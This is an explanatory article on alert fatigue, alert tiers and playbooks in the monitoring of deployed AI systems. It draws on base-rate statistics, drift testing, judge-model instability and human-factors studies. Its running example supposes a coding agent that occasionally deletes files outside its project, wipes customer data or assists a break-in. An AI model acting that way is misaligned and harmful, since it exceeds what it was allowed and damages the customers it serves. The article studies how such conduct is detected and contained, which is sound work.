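# Alert Fatigue and Response Playbooks in the Monitoring of AI Systems

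## What alerts, tiers and playbooks are

Alert fatigue is the tendency of people to pay less attention to alerts, and respond to them less, when alerts are frequent and mostly need no action. Nurses, plant operators and software engineers have long experienced it. Companies that run AI systems now face it too, because they use monitors to check those systems. A monitor is a rule, a statistical test or a second AI model that examines a running system's inputs, outputs or actions. It can raise an alert, which is a message that calls for a response from a person or a program. A large service can produce more alerts than its staff can read, and many may be false positives, which are alerts raised when nothing is wrong.

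Teams usually use tiers and playbooks to keep alerts usable. An alert tier is a class of alerts that share a severity, a response deadline and a responder, so that a suspected break-in wakes someone at night while a slow rise in failed requests waits for working hours. A playbook (also called a runbook) is a written set of steps for responding to a given kind or tier of alert, which the team agrees on before the alert arrives.

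Suppose a company's coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software for users, handles 10 million sessions a month. In 10 of those sessions, something seriously harmful happens, such as the agent wiping a customer's data or helping a user with a break-in. The base rate, the share of sessions in which the problem occurs, is one in a million. No staff could read 10 million transcripts to find 10, so the company needs monitors to search them and a plan for what staff will do when a monitor raises an alert.

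### What operators watch

Ordinary software tends to fail visibly, as when a page does not load or a request returns an error. But an AI system can stay online and return well-formed answers while those answers get steadily worse, so operators monitor more than the servers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and sorted what operators monitor into five layers, from the incoming data to the business that uses the results.

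Data is the oldest concern. Drift is change over time in the data a model receives, or in how inputs relate to correct outputs. If the coding agent's customers move to a new programming language, its inputs drift, and a statistical test that compares this month's requests with last month's will detect the change. The test doesn't show whether the agent now writes worse code. Only two of the 94 sources monitor changes in how inputs relate to correct outputs, probably because correct answers tend to arrive late or never.

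Output quality raises the same difficulty, because generated text has no answer key. Many operators have another language model grade the text for correctness and relevance, but the grade is a stand-in for what a user or an expert would think. For misuse, operators combine trained classifiers, fixed rules and human review to look for harmful requests and replies. Monitoring an agent also requires examining its whole sequence of steps, since a satisfactory final answer can hide an endless loop, an invalid tool call or an unsafe action. Operators also track service health, which includes response times, error rates and cost.

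The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the field differently. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Large-scale impacts are hard to connect to any alert because practitioners lack agreed metrics for a system's effects on human well-being, and without a metric nobody can say what value should trigger an alert.

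No source in the review by Naveed and colleagues covers all five of their layers, and only eight cover four. These gaps can mislead whoever receives the alerts, because a monitor may report bad code from the agent when the fault lies in a data pipeline that no monitor covers.

### One alert through six stages

The same review divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyze and respond. A single alert about the coding agent can pass through all six.

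In the define stage, the company's engineers decide what to measure and what counts as abnormal. They choose a baseline for comparison and a threshold, the score or measurement at which the monitor raises an alert. Suppose they have a classifier score every session from 0 to 1 for signs of destructive behavior, and set the threshold at 0.9. People still make many of these choices by hand, sometimes with help from software. Two teams using the same classifier with different thresholds can have very different workloads.

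Observing means collecting evidence without judging whether anything is wrong. Software records each prompt, each reply and each command the agent runs, and links them into a trace so an engineer can later follow the session from start to finish.

Detection turns the record into a candidate finding. In one session, the agent deletes a folder outside its project, and the classifier gives the session a score of 0.94. Other monitors could have produced the same finding, such as a fixed rule that forbids deletions outside the project or a second language model that reads the trace and grades the agent's conduct.

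At the notify stage, an automatic message with the session's identifier and score goes to the on-call engineer's phone.

Analysis begins when the engineer opens the trace. The first step is triage, a quick judgment of whether the alert is real and how urgent it is. If the user had asked the agent to clear out old backups, the alert is a false positive and the engineer closes it. If nobody asked for the deletion, the engineer has to find the root cause, which might be a misleading instruction in a file, a fault in the tool that reports the current folder, or a recent update to the model. Finding the root cause is the most commonly reported challenge in the review, appearing in 31 sources.

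Only the respond stage changes anything in the system. The engineer suspends the session and revokes the agent's access to the customer's files. This is called containment, and it stops harm from spreading before anyone knows the cause. If the deletions touch several customers, the engineer escalates the alert, which means passing it to someone with more authority or expertise. Naveed and colleagues count a technique as a response only if it changes the system or triggers a change, so they write that "generating an alert alone does not constitute remediation".

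Of these stages, detection and alerting are mostly automated, while analysis remains largely manual. The automated responses that the sources describe are mainly blocking unacceptable output and retraining the model, and people usually choose these actions in advance. A company can therefore generate many more alerts in an afternoon by lowering a threshold, but it cannot add engineers that quickly to handle them. According to the review, adding monitors or making them more sensitive often increases the manual work without improving the response.

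The counts reflect what vendors and researchers write about. Of the 94 sources, 39 are websites for monitoring tools, and only nine report a test of monitoring in live production. A company's internal procedure for handling a runaway agent would seldom appear in such a collection, so the gap on the response side may be somewhat smaller in practice than it is in these sources.

### Log entries, dashboard figures and alerts

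Most of what a monitor records should never interrupt anyone. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, a text on site reliability engineering (keeping large online services running), lists three valid outputs of monitoring: alerts, which a person must act on immediately; tickets, which a person must act on within days; and logs, which nobody reads unless something else prompts them to. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from the company's book on the same subject, uses "alert" more broadly, for any notification that a system sends to a person, and calls the urgent kind a page. It also describes the dashboard, a prebuilt display of a service's main measurements.

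| Output | How a person comes to see it | When someone must act | Example from the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | By searching for it | Only if an investigation calls for it | A command that the agent ran |
| Dashboard figure | By opening the dashboard | At the viewer's discretion | The share of sessions above the threshold this week |
| Ticket | In a work queue | Within days | A gradual rise in code that fails its tests |
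| Page | On a phone or pager | At once | A deletion outside the project folder |

The rows differ in how much of someone's time they require, but the same measurement can appear in all of them. For example, a deletion creates a log entry, adds to a weekly figure and, past a certain threshold, sets off a page.

### Why an alarm needs a response

Industrial plants have a strict definition of an alarm. *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), a technical report from the International Society of Automation (ISA), reprints the definition from the society's alarm standard, ISA-18.2. An alarm is a sound or visible signal that alerts an operator to a malfunction, a process deviation or another abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". According to *To be an alarm or not to be*, a commentary on the standard by the consultancy exida, a signal should not be an alarm if the operator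 only needs to acknowledge it.

Under the reading in exida's *Alarm Management*, the rest of the definition also excludes signals meant for a manager or a maintenance technician, because they do not address the operator. It excludes a signal that a pump has stopped during normal operation as well. A measurement may cross a limit and be logged without raising an alarm.

The word "alert" can mislead readers who move between fields. As exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm* points out, ISA-18.2 uses it for notifications that do not qualify as alarms. In software and AI monitoring, an alert calls for a response, like a plant operator's alarm.

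IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the international standard that grew out of ISA-18.2, describes the purpose of an alarm system as both notifying operators of abnormal conditions and supporting their response. Its clauses cover the justification of individual alarms, the removal of rejected ones and the procedures for responding to the rest.

A message that the coding agent's inputs have drifted since last month fails the test if nobody has to act on it, and it belongs on a dashboard. To make it a proper alert, the company would have to give it a tier, which sets who responds and how soon, and a playbook, which sets out what they do.

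Software engineers also hold that every alarm should have a prepared response, but Google's rules complicate this. One rule is that "every page should be actionable." Another is that a problem which merits only a robotic response should not page anyone, since a program could deal with it. Taken literally, the second rule is hard to reconcile with prepared responses. The two are compatible if the playbook specifies who acts, how fast and how to contain the harm, and leaves the diagnosis to the engineer. AI systems probably need that division more than most, because they can fail in ways that nobody has listed in advance.

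### Where the ideas came from

The best-known alarm flood happened in 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain from the reactor for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A control-room light showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators assumed the valve had shut. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reported that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones so that operators could concentrate on the rest.

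It is hard to say how much the alarms contributed, because the President's Commission listed them among several failings, and fewer alarms would have fixed only some of these. The Commission found that the operators' training was greatly deficient and that the written procedures for this kind of accident, the plant's playbook, were confusing enough to lead operators into the wrong actions. Thirteen months earlier, a senior engineer at the reactor system's supplier had noted that operators in a similar accident had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. The engineer urged clear new instructions, but none followed.

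Guidance on alarms for industry in general took another two decades. According to the IEC, an association of equipment users published a guide to alarm systems in 1999, ISA-18.2 followed in 2009, and the first international edition came out in 2014.

Hospitals have had this problem with bedside monitors, which sound when a patient's heart rate or oxygen level crosses a limit but may also sound because a sensor has slipped. Clinicians call it alarm fatigue. Security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's networks for intruders, face long queues of alerts from detection software and routinely use the terms triage, escalation and playbook.

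AI monitoring most closely resembles software on-call practice, in which engineers take turns answering urgent alerts. Google describes how the team behind Bigtable, its internal storage service, received emails whenever the service came close to missing its performance target and pages when it missed. The team spent much of its time sorting through these alerts and often overlooked the problems that affected users. It then temporarily loosened the target, switched off the emails and used the time to repair the underlying faults. Google says this led to faster progress toward a better service, but gives no figures. Because the team reduced the alerts and made the repairs during the same period, it is unclear how much each contributed.

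Practitioners now describe a similar gap in AI. In April and May 2025, NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, for federal staff, outside experts and members of its AI consortium. The attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216, although the published total is "over 250". Rao and colleagues grouped the remarks by theme and published many of them anonymously, nearly word for word, from notes. They do not say how many attendees shared each complaint, so the remarks are better evidence of what troubles practitioners than of how common each problem is.

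Several of the complaints are about what happens after detection. Attendees wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. One question was "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Another remark was that, without guidance for reporting and handling incidents, it is unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

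## Why most alerts about rare problems are false

Suppose the company with the coding agent buys a monitor that catches 99% of seriously harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. In a month with 10 million sessions, 10 of them harmful, the monitor catches about 10. It also flags about 10,000 harmless sessions, so the engineers receive roughly 10,010 alerts, nearly all of them false positives. Precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, is about 0.1%. If triage takes five minutes per alert, finding the roughly 10 harmful sessions takes more than 800 hours a month, or the work of about five full-time engineers.

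The result surprises people because they tend to confuse the 0.1% chance that the monitor flags a harmless session with the 99.9% chance that a flagged session is harmless.

### Bayes' rule for alerts

Precision depends on the base rate, the detection rate (the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that it flags). Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines them:

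precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all sessions that are both harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the sessions that are harmless and flagged. For the coding agent, the numerator is 0.000001 × 0.99, or about one in a million, and the harmless part of the denominator is about one in a thousand. The harmless part is about a thousand times larger, so it almost completely determines the answer.

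The monitor is still useful. An engineer would have to read about a million randomly chosen sessions to find a harmful one, but only about a thousand sessions flagged by the monitor. Because harmful sessions are so rare, nearly all alerts are false even with this thousandfold improvement.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. It begins with the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

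Axelsson then imagined a small office network with a million log records and two break-ins a day, each break-in leaving traces in 10 records. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. The detection rate mattered much less. Cutting it from 100% to 70% at the lower false positive rate reduced the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson assumed these inputs because figures on real break-ins were hard to get, but the conclusion holds wherever harmless events vastly outnumber harmful ones.

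The coding agent's base rate is one-twentieth of the one in Axelsson's example, so its monitor needs an even lower false-positive rate. The figures below assume that the monitor detects 99% of real problems.

| False positive rate | False alerts a month | True alerts a month | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
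| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

For half the alerts to be true, the false positive rate must therefore be about one in a million, the same as the base rate. That is a thousand times lower than the rate of the monitor the company bought. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add one true alert every 10 months.

If the fault were more common, appearing in 5% of sessions, 98% of the same monitor's alerts would be true. This is one reason to run a second filtering stage on sessions that a first monitor has flagged, since harmful sessions are far more common among them. It is also why precision measured on a test set in which half the examples are harmful is almost useless for predicting precision on live traffic.

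In practice the company doesn't know its base rate, because it only knows about the harmful sessions that someone found. If the true number were 100 a month, precision would be about 1%. Growth may lower the base rate, however. Axelsson expected log volumes to rise faster than break-ins, and the same may happen with traffic and harmful sessions at a popular AI service.

### Many tests at once

So far each session has had one check. Drift monitors run many more because they usually test each input variable, or feature, separately. Features include prompt length and a project's programming language.

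Suppose the company tests 200 features a day at the 1% level, meaning that each test has a 1% chance of flagging a feature that has not changed. If none of the features has changed, the tests will produce an average of two false alarms a day, or 60 a month. If the tests are also independent, the chance of a day without false alarms is 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13%, so the team can expect at least one on about 87% of days. In practice, features are rarely independent, since long prompts and large projects tend to go together. The average is still two a day, but the false alarms bunch together on fewer days.

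Statisticians have standard corrections for this. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 200 features would be tested at 0.005%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 1% a day. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of flags that are false.

Stricter cut-offs also miss more real drift. In a simple test of whether an average has moved, if a 1% cut-off catches a shift nine times in ten, a 0.005% cut-off catches the same shift only about four times in ten. Benjamini-Hochberg misses less drift, so it is probably the better choice for a team that can tolerate investigating an occasional false alert. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) uses it to monitor many features at once. Whichever correction a team uses, it still has to decide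 how much drift it can tolerate missing when it sets its thresholds.

### Sample size and differences that do not matter

A large service also has too much data for significance tests. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a common drift test, measures the largest distance between two cumulative distributions, as *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) describes. For prompt length, the test finds the length at which the share of shorter prompts differs most between last month and this month. At the 5% level, with the same large number of records n in each month, it flags any gap above roughly 1.36 × √(2/n).

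The gap has to reach about 0.06 to raise an alert with 1,000 records on each side, but 0.002 is enough with a million. At that size, the test would raise an alert if the share of prompts under 500 words went from 60.0% to 60.2%. The difference between the two months would be real, but few engineers would do anything about it. Statistical significance is evidence that a difference exists, and with enough records almost every real difference becomes significant, including those with no effect on the agent's code.

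The usual remedy is to measure how big the difference is. *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (2022) recommends measures of effect size, which express a difference on a scale that does not depend on the number of records. Amazon's drift monitor uses a similar idea. According to *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), the tool can test whether two averages differ by more than a tolerance the user sets, whereas an ordinary test checks whether they differ at all.

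Fixed cut-offs on the size of a difference can cause false alerts when there is too little data. Banks and other companies often use the Population Stability Index (PSI), which sorts a feature's values into bins and adds up how far each bin's share has moved. By convention, a value of 0.25 or more calls for action. Ba points out that the conventional cut-offs have no statistical basis, because random variation alone produces larger values in smaller samples. With 10 bins, a large reference set and no drift, the formula gives an average PSI of about 0.18 for a batch of 50 records and 0.045 for a batch of 200.

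Singh (2026) observed this in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, which simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features and no drift. With a PSI cut-off of 0.2, batches of 50 records set off an alarm on all 30 days, batches of 150 on about 12 days, and batches of 200 on fewer than two. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test averaged fewer than 0.5 alarm days out of 30. That is suspiciously few, since 14 independent tests at the 5% level should produce at least one false alarm on about half of all days, so Singh's alarm probably required more than one feature to be flagged. Singh also credits the Bonferroni correction with far fewer false alarms, but the published counts are the same with and without it. The PSI result is more credible because the theory predicts its direction.

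### Seasonal changes and missing answers

A change can also be large, real and harmless. The coding agent may get more beginners' questions every September when university courses start, and a test that compares September with August will report drift. Nine of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed mention that drift is hard to tell from seasonal variation and noise. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports the same complaint from focus groups with 37 practitioners, mostly from banking, financial technology and online retail. One said that it is easy to monitor whether metrics rise or fall, but the tricky thing is that "they naturally go up or down."

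*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes an online shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. Page visits from younger users suddenly drop, and a drift alert goes off. A marketing campaign may have brought in older shoppers for a week, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how young customers behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have corrupted the input by changing the format of a data table, in which case the engineer should repair the pipeline. The alert looks the same in every case. To choose the right response, the engineer needs campaign calendars, pipeline logs and market news, none of which the drift test uses.

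Correct answers would settle many of these questions, and a team cannot work out the precision of its alerts without them, but they often come late. The shop learns whether a customer has left only after a set period, which may be a month or a year. A bug in the coding agent's work may surface weeks later, or the customer may fix it and tell nobody. Acting on an alert can also prevent the team from getting an answer. If an engineer suspends a session just before a deletion, the company may never learn whether the agent would have gone through with it.

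Teams use changes in a model's inputs as a stand-in for changes in its quality. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024), in *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models*, argue that alerting on every such change produces many false alarms, because inputs can drift while the model's answers stay good. They propose that marketing staff, data engineers and other experts describe likely events in advance, including how each would shift the data and what to do about it. When drift appears, software compares the new data with each description and attaches the best matches to the alert. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) proposes mapping the causes and effects around the model so that software can trace a shift to its source.

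Both ideas address a real gap. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, note that drift tests often give little information about why a distribution changed, and that poorly explained alerts can add to alert fatigue. But there is little evidence for either idea. The 2024 proposal was tested only on simulated scenarios, and none of the practitioners in the 2025 focus groups used prepared scenarios or causal graphs in production; they phoned an analyst instead. One team treated a shift as important only when several measurements moved together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the model's predictions. The team said this simpler method gave a much cleaner signal.

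### Language models as judges

A language model that grades another model's output can give different grades to the same text, partly because of temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which grading models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature one.

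Judge models can change their verdicts on identical inputs even at temperature zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) used that setting to ask four judges from Google and Anthropic which of two answers was better, repeating each comparison 10 times. The most stable judge changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while the least stable changed up to 9.7%. The changes were concentrated in close calls. Among items on which the main judge changed its verdict at least once, about 40% of verdicts flipped, but its overall ranking of the competing models hardly changed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two small OpenAI models at the default temperature on deliberately well-matched answers, repeating each question 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict.

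These experiments mostly compared pairs of answers, whereas a monitor usually judges one session at a time. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested something closer to that task. Three open-weight models labeled each summary as accurate or inaccurate three times. Agreement between a judge's own runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Switching off the randomness made the judges slightly less accurate against human labels. Taking a majority vote over the three runs made them one to three percentage points more accurate, but a monitor that did this would have to check every session three times.

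Newer judges may be more consistent, and most of the coding agent's sessions probably score far from the threshold. But even if only one session in 1,000 scored close to it, chance would help decide whether each of 10,000 sessions a month raised an alert. An engineer who reran the judge to check an alert might also get the opposite answer. A weekly average of the judge's scores is much less affected, because random errors in single verdicts largely cancel out. The scores are therefore safer to use on a dashboard than to trigger a page.

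### One fault, many alerts

Monitors that watch connected parts of a system tend to go off together. If the tool that reports the coding agent's current folder breaks, the agent starts deleting files in the wrong place. More of its code then fails tests, the judge's scores fall, and the drift monitor detects angrier prompts from users. Each monitor may also raise an alert for every affected session, so the engineers could receive several thousand alerts about a single fault.

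Practitioners in the 2025 focus groups described milder versions. At one company, engineers noticed that a model was handling fewer requests and eventually found that a feature from an upstream system was arriving empty. At another, a configuration change in the incoming data passed through several stages before it showed up as a rise in false positives, and tracing it took two busy weeks. Naveed and colleagues list merging related alerts from a single failure as an open problem.

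### False alerts and alerts that need no action

Many of the alerts in these examples were true but needed no action, because what they reported was trivial, expected or already being handled. The two months of prompts did differ by 0.002, the September beginners were real, and the thousandth alert about the broken folder tool described a real deletion. A false alert reports a problem that does not exist. People in the field often call both kinds "false positives", as some of the focus-group participants did, so a published false positive rate may cover either or both.

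A correct alert about a trivial difference takes about as much work to handle as a false one. The engineer stops other work, opens the trace, reads enough to understand it and closes the alert, and nothing in the system changes. After enough of these, the engineer has good reason to expect the next alert to end the same way. A drift monitor that compares two sets of a million records can detect differences too small to matter, so it could be right about nearly every difference it reported and still wear out the engineers who read its alerts.

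False alerts and true but pointless alerts need different fixes, however. A team can reduce false alerts with a more accurate monitor or a stricter threshold. Better detection will not help with alerts that are true but pointless, so the team has to change what counts as an alert, for example by setting a minimum size for a difference or moving the measurement to a dashboard. A team that marks every finished alert only as "closed" has no record of which fix it needs.

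## How people respond to frequent false alerts

An engineer who has closed thousands of false alerts may start leaving new ones unopened. Researchers have three main explanations for this. The first is desensitization, in which people react less to a signal the more often they encounter it, much as they stop hearing a ticking clock. The second is overload, in which people are willing to respond but don't have time for all the alerts. The third is discounting, in which people have learned that the alerts are usually wrong, so they treat most of them as not worth the effort.

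| Explanation | When responses should fall | What should restore them |
|---|---|---|
| Desensitization | As weeks pass, even if the alerts are few and accurate | A new sound, color or wording |
| Overload | When alerts or other work pile up, even if the alerts are accurate | More staff or fewer alerts |
| Discounting | When precision is low, even if staff have time to spare | Higher precision, once staff have noticed it |

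The overload and discounting explanations overlap in practice. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) count uninformative alerts as a cause of overload, because people have to work to tell them from useful ones. But the difference matters to a company deciding what to spend money on, because hiring more engineers would relieve overload and do little about discounting.

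Discounting alerts can also be sensible for the engineer. Finding one of the coding agent's harmful sessions takes about 83 hours of triage. The company may consider that time well spent if it catches a wiped database, but the engineer has to do the triage, does not bear the customer's loss, and has other work that will show results the same day.

### Compliance and reliance

People can trust a monitor in two ways. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. The engineer complies by opening a trace when the monitor flags it, and relies on the monitor by leaving the other 9.99 million sessions unread.

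In theory, compliance (acting on alerts) should depend only on how often alerts are true, and reliance (assuming all is well without an alert) only on how often problems occur while the monitor is silent. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports experiments in which misses lowered only reliance while false alarms lowered both, which suggests that false alarms do more damage. People who have heard too many false alarms may lose confidence in the whole system, including its silences. In some other studies, though, misses also reduced compliance slightly.

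For the coding agent, a loss of reliance would make almost no practical difference. If an engineer stopped trusting that no alert meant no problem and read 300 randomly chosen sessions, the chance that even one was harmful would be about 0.03%. The company therefore depends almost entirely on compliance, meaning that engineers act on the alerts they receive. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) cites earlier work suggesting that a person with an automatic aid may outperform a person alone only when the aid's false alarm rate is fairly low.

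### Responses that match an alarm's reliability

The classic laboratory evidence that people discount unreliable alarms comes from *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995). The researchers interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

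Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy when the alarms look alike. If a quarter of them are true, someone who answers a random quarter catches only a quarter of the real problems, and three out of four answers still go to false alarms. The best policy is to answer every alarm if answering is worth the trouble on average, and none otherwise.

If engineers opened the coding agent monitor's alerts at the same rate as the alerts were true, they would open about 10 of the 10,010 each month. If they chose at random, they would open a true one about once every eight years. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the student results, because at least 25% of the students' alarms were true. Engineers should also do better than chance, because they can use an alert's score and wording to decide whether to open it.

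Labeling alerts as urgent may not help much. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the urgency of an alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly. If that holds for engineers, marking an alert as critical will do little to get a response when most critical alerts are false.

People respond differently to alarms they can check. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) reviews experiments in which operators who knew that a system was unreliable checked its alarms more often, and so took longer to respond. Operators who couldn't check the alarms tended to obey all of them or ignore all of them. An engineer with a full trace is better off because they can check the alert, provided that reading the trace doesn't take too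 long.

Layman and Roden then ran a test with 52 volunteers, mostly recruited through computing mailing lists and university security courses, who played junior security analysts. The alarms concerned "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. Participants decided whether to escalate each alarm to a senior analyst, and could consult a short playbook. Each participant saw 50 alarms, of which 25 were false in one group and 43 (86%) were false in the other.

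Both groups caught most of the true alarms, with medians of 83% and 86%. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and a median of 33% of its escalations were correct, compared with 80% in the other group. One member of the group with more false alarms reported escalating extra alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

Layman and Roden conclude that a lower false alarm rate would make analysts substantially more accurate, but most of the gap in precision between their two groups follows from the base rate, the share of alarms that are true. An analyst who escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones would make 20 correct escalations and five wrong ones if given 25 of each, for a precision of 80%. With seven true alarms and 43 false ones, that precision would fall to about 39%. The two groups also judged nearly the same share of alarms correctly, 75% and 76% on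 average. The clearer change in behavior was in the time per alarm, which rose from about 16 seconds to 21 at the higher false alarm rate.

False alerts may therefore use up staff time both by adding to the queue and by making each item slower to judge. The experiment provides little evidence about fatigue itself, because each session lasted about an hour, the volunteers had nothing else to do, and none of them had months of experience with a bad alarm system.

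### Missing rare problems

An engineer who opens an alert may still fail to recognize a real problem. Psychologists have studied this failure in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, their participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the searches, but 30% when they appeared in 1% of them.

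*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people were much more willing to answer that no target was there, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. People who miss a rare target can usually still see it, but they want stronger evidence before they report it. This resembles discounting, but it affects the judgment people make after opening an alert rather than the decision to open it.

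*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers a competing account, attributing the misses mainly to attention drifting when nothing turns up for a long time. This suggests giving engineers breaks or more varied work, whereas the view that they demand too much evidence suggests changing the standard they apply.

Professionals, too, miss targets more often when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of this effect in radiologists and airport screeners, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between experts and novices. The effect has been hard to reduce, but inserting searches with known targets, followed by feedback, did reduce it. The benefit was greatest for the kind of target the researchers had inserted, which suggests that practice on planted deletions would help an engineer spot real deletions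 more than data leaks.

Most of these experiments used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of searches, but only one in 1,000 of the coding agent's alerts is true. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied targets that appeared at closer to that rate, using records from an airport-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If engineers did as badly, they would recognize about three of the 10 harmful sessions a month even if they opened every alert.

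That estimate is rough. The game varied how rare each kind of item was, not how rare illegal items were as a whole, so it may be closest to a queue where an unusual type of harm appears among more familiar ones. Players also had to spot an object quickly in a picture, whereas an engineer can spend five minutes reasoning through a trace. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger shift when participants learned after every search whether they had been right, and smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Engineers often don't get that feedback, so both findings suggest that the laboratory figures overstate the shift that would occur in an alert queue.

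### Alarms in hospitals and security teams

Hospitals have the best counts of the alarms staff face in a working day. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units, with 77 beds in total, over 31 days. There were 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but the audible ones came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

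Trained nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* reports that accuracy ranged from 3.3% to 68.7% across the six alarm types. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment.

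Drew and colleagues measured alarms, not nurses' responses to them, so their figures describe the conditions for alarm fatigue but don't show how much of it there was. They cite a death in 2010 as an example of its consequences. The patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

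Ancker and colleagues measured how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to almost 1.6 million alerts between 2010 and mid-2013. Most were reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccine that was due, and the rest warned about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any given one. A clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept about 14% with one more per visit. Repetition separately reduced acceptance, which fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year rose by five percentage points. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 88% of its repeats, while those who had accepted it dismissed 52%.

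The number of patients or visits a clinician handled in a year made no measurable difference. This is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the overload explanation, because Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions during a visit. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which does not fit any version of that explanation. The cause may be some feature of their patients that the records did not capture.

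To test desensitization, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders. Only one showed an early peak and then a decline, and it was a flu-shot reminder, which naturally matters less late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization, and a randomized trial they cite offers evidence of it. When doctors received repeated prompts in an electronic record to recruit patients for a clinical trial, their response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

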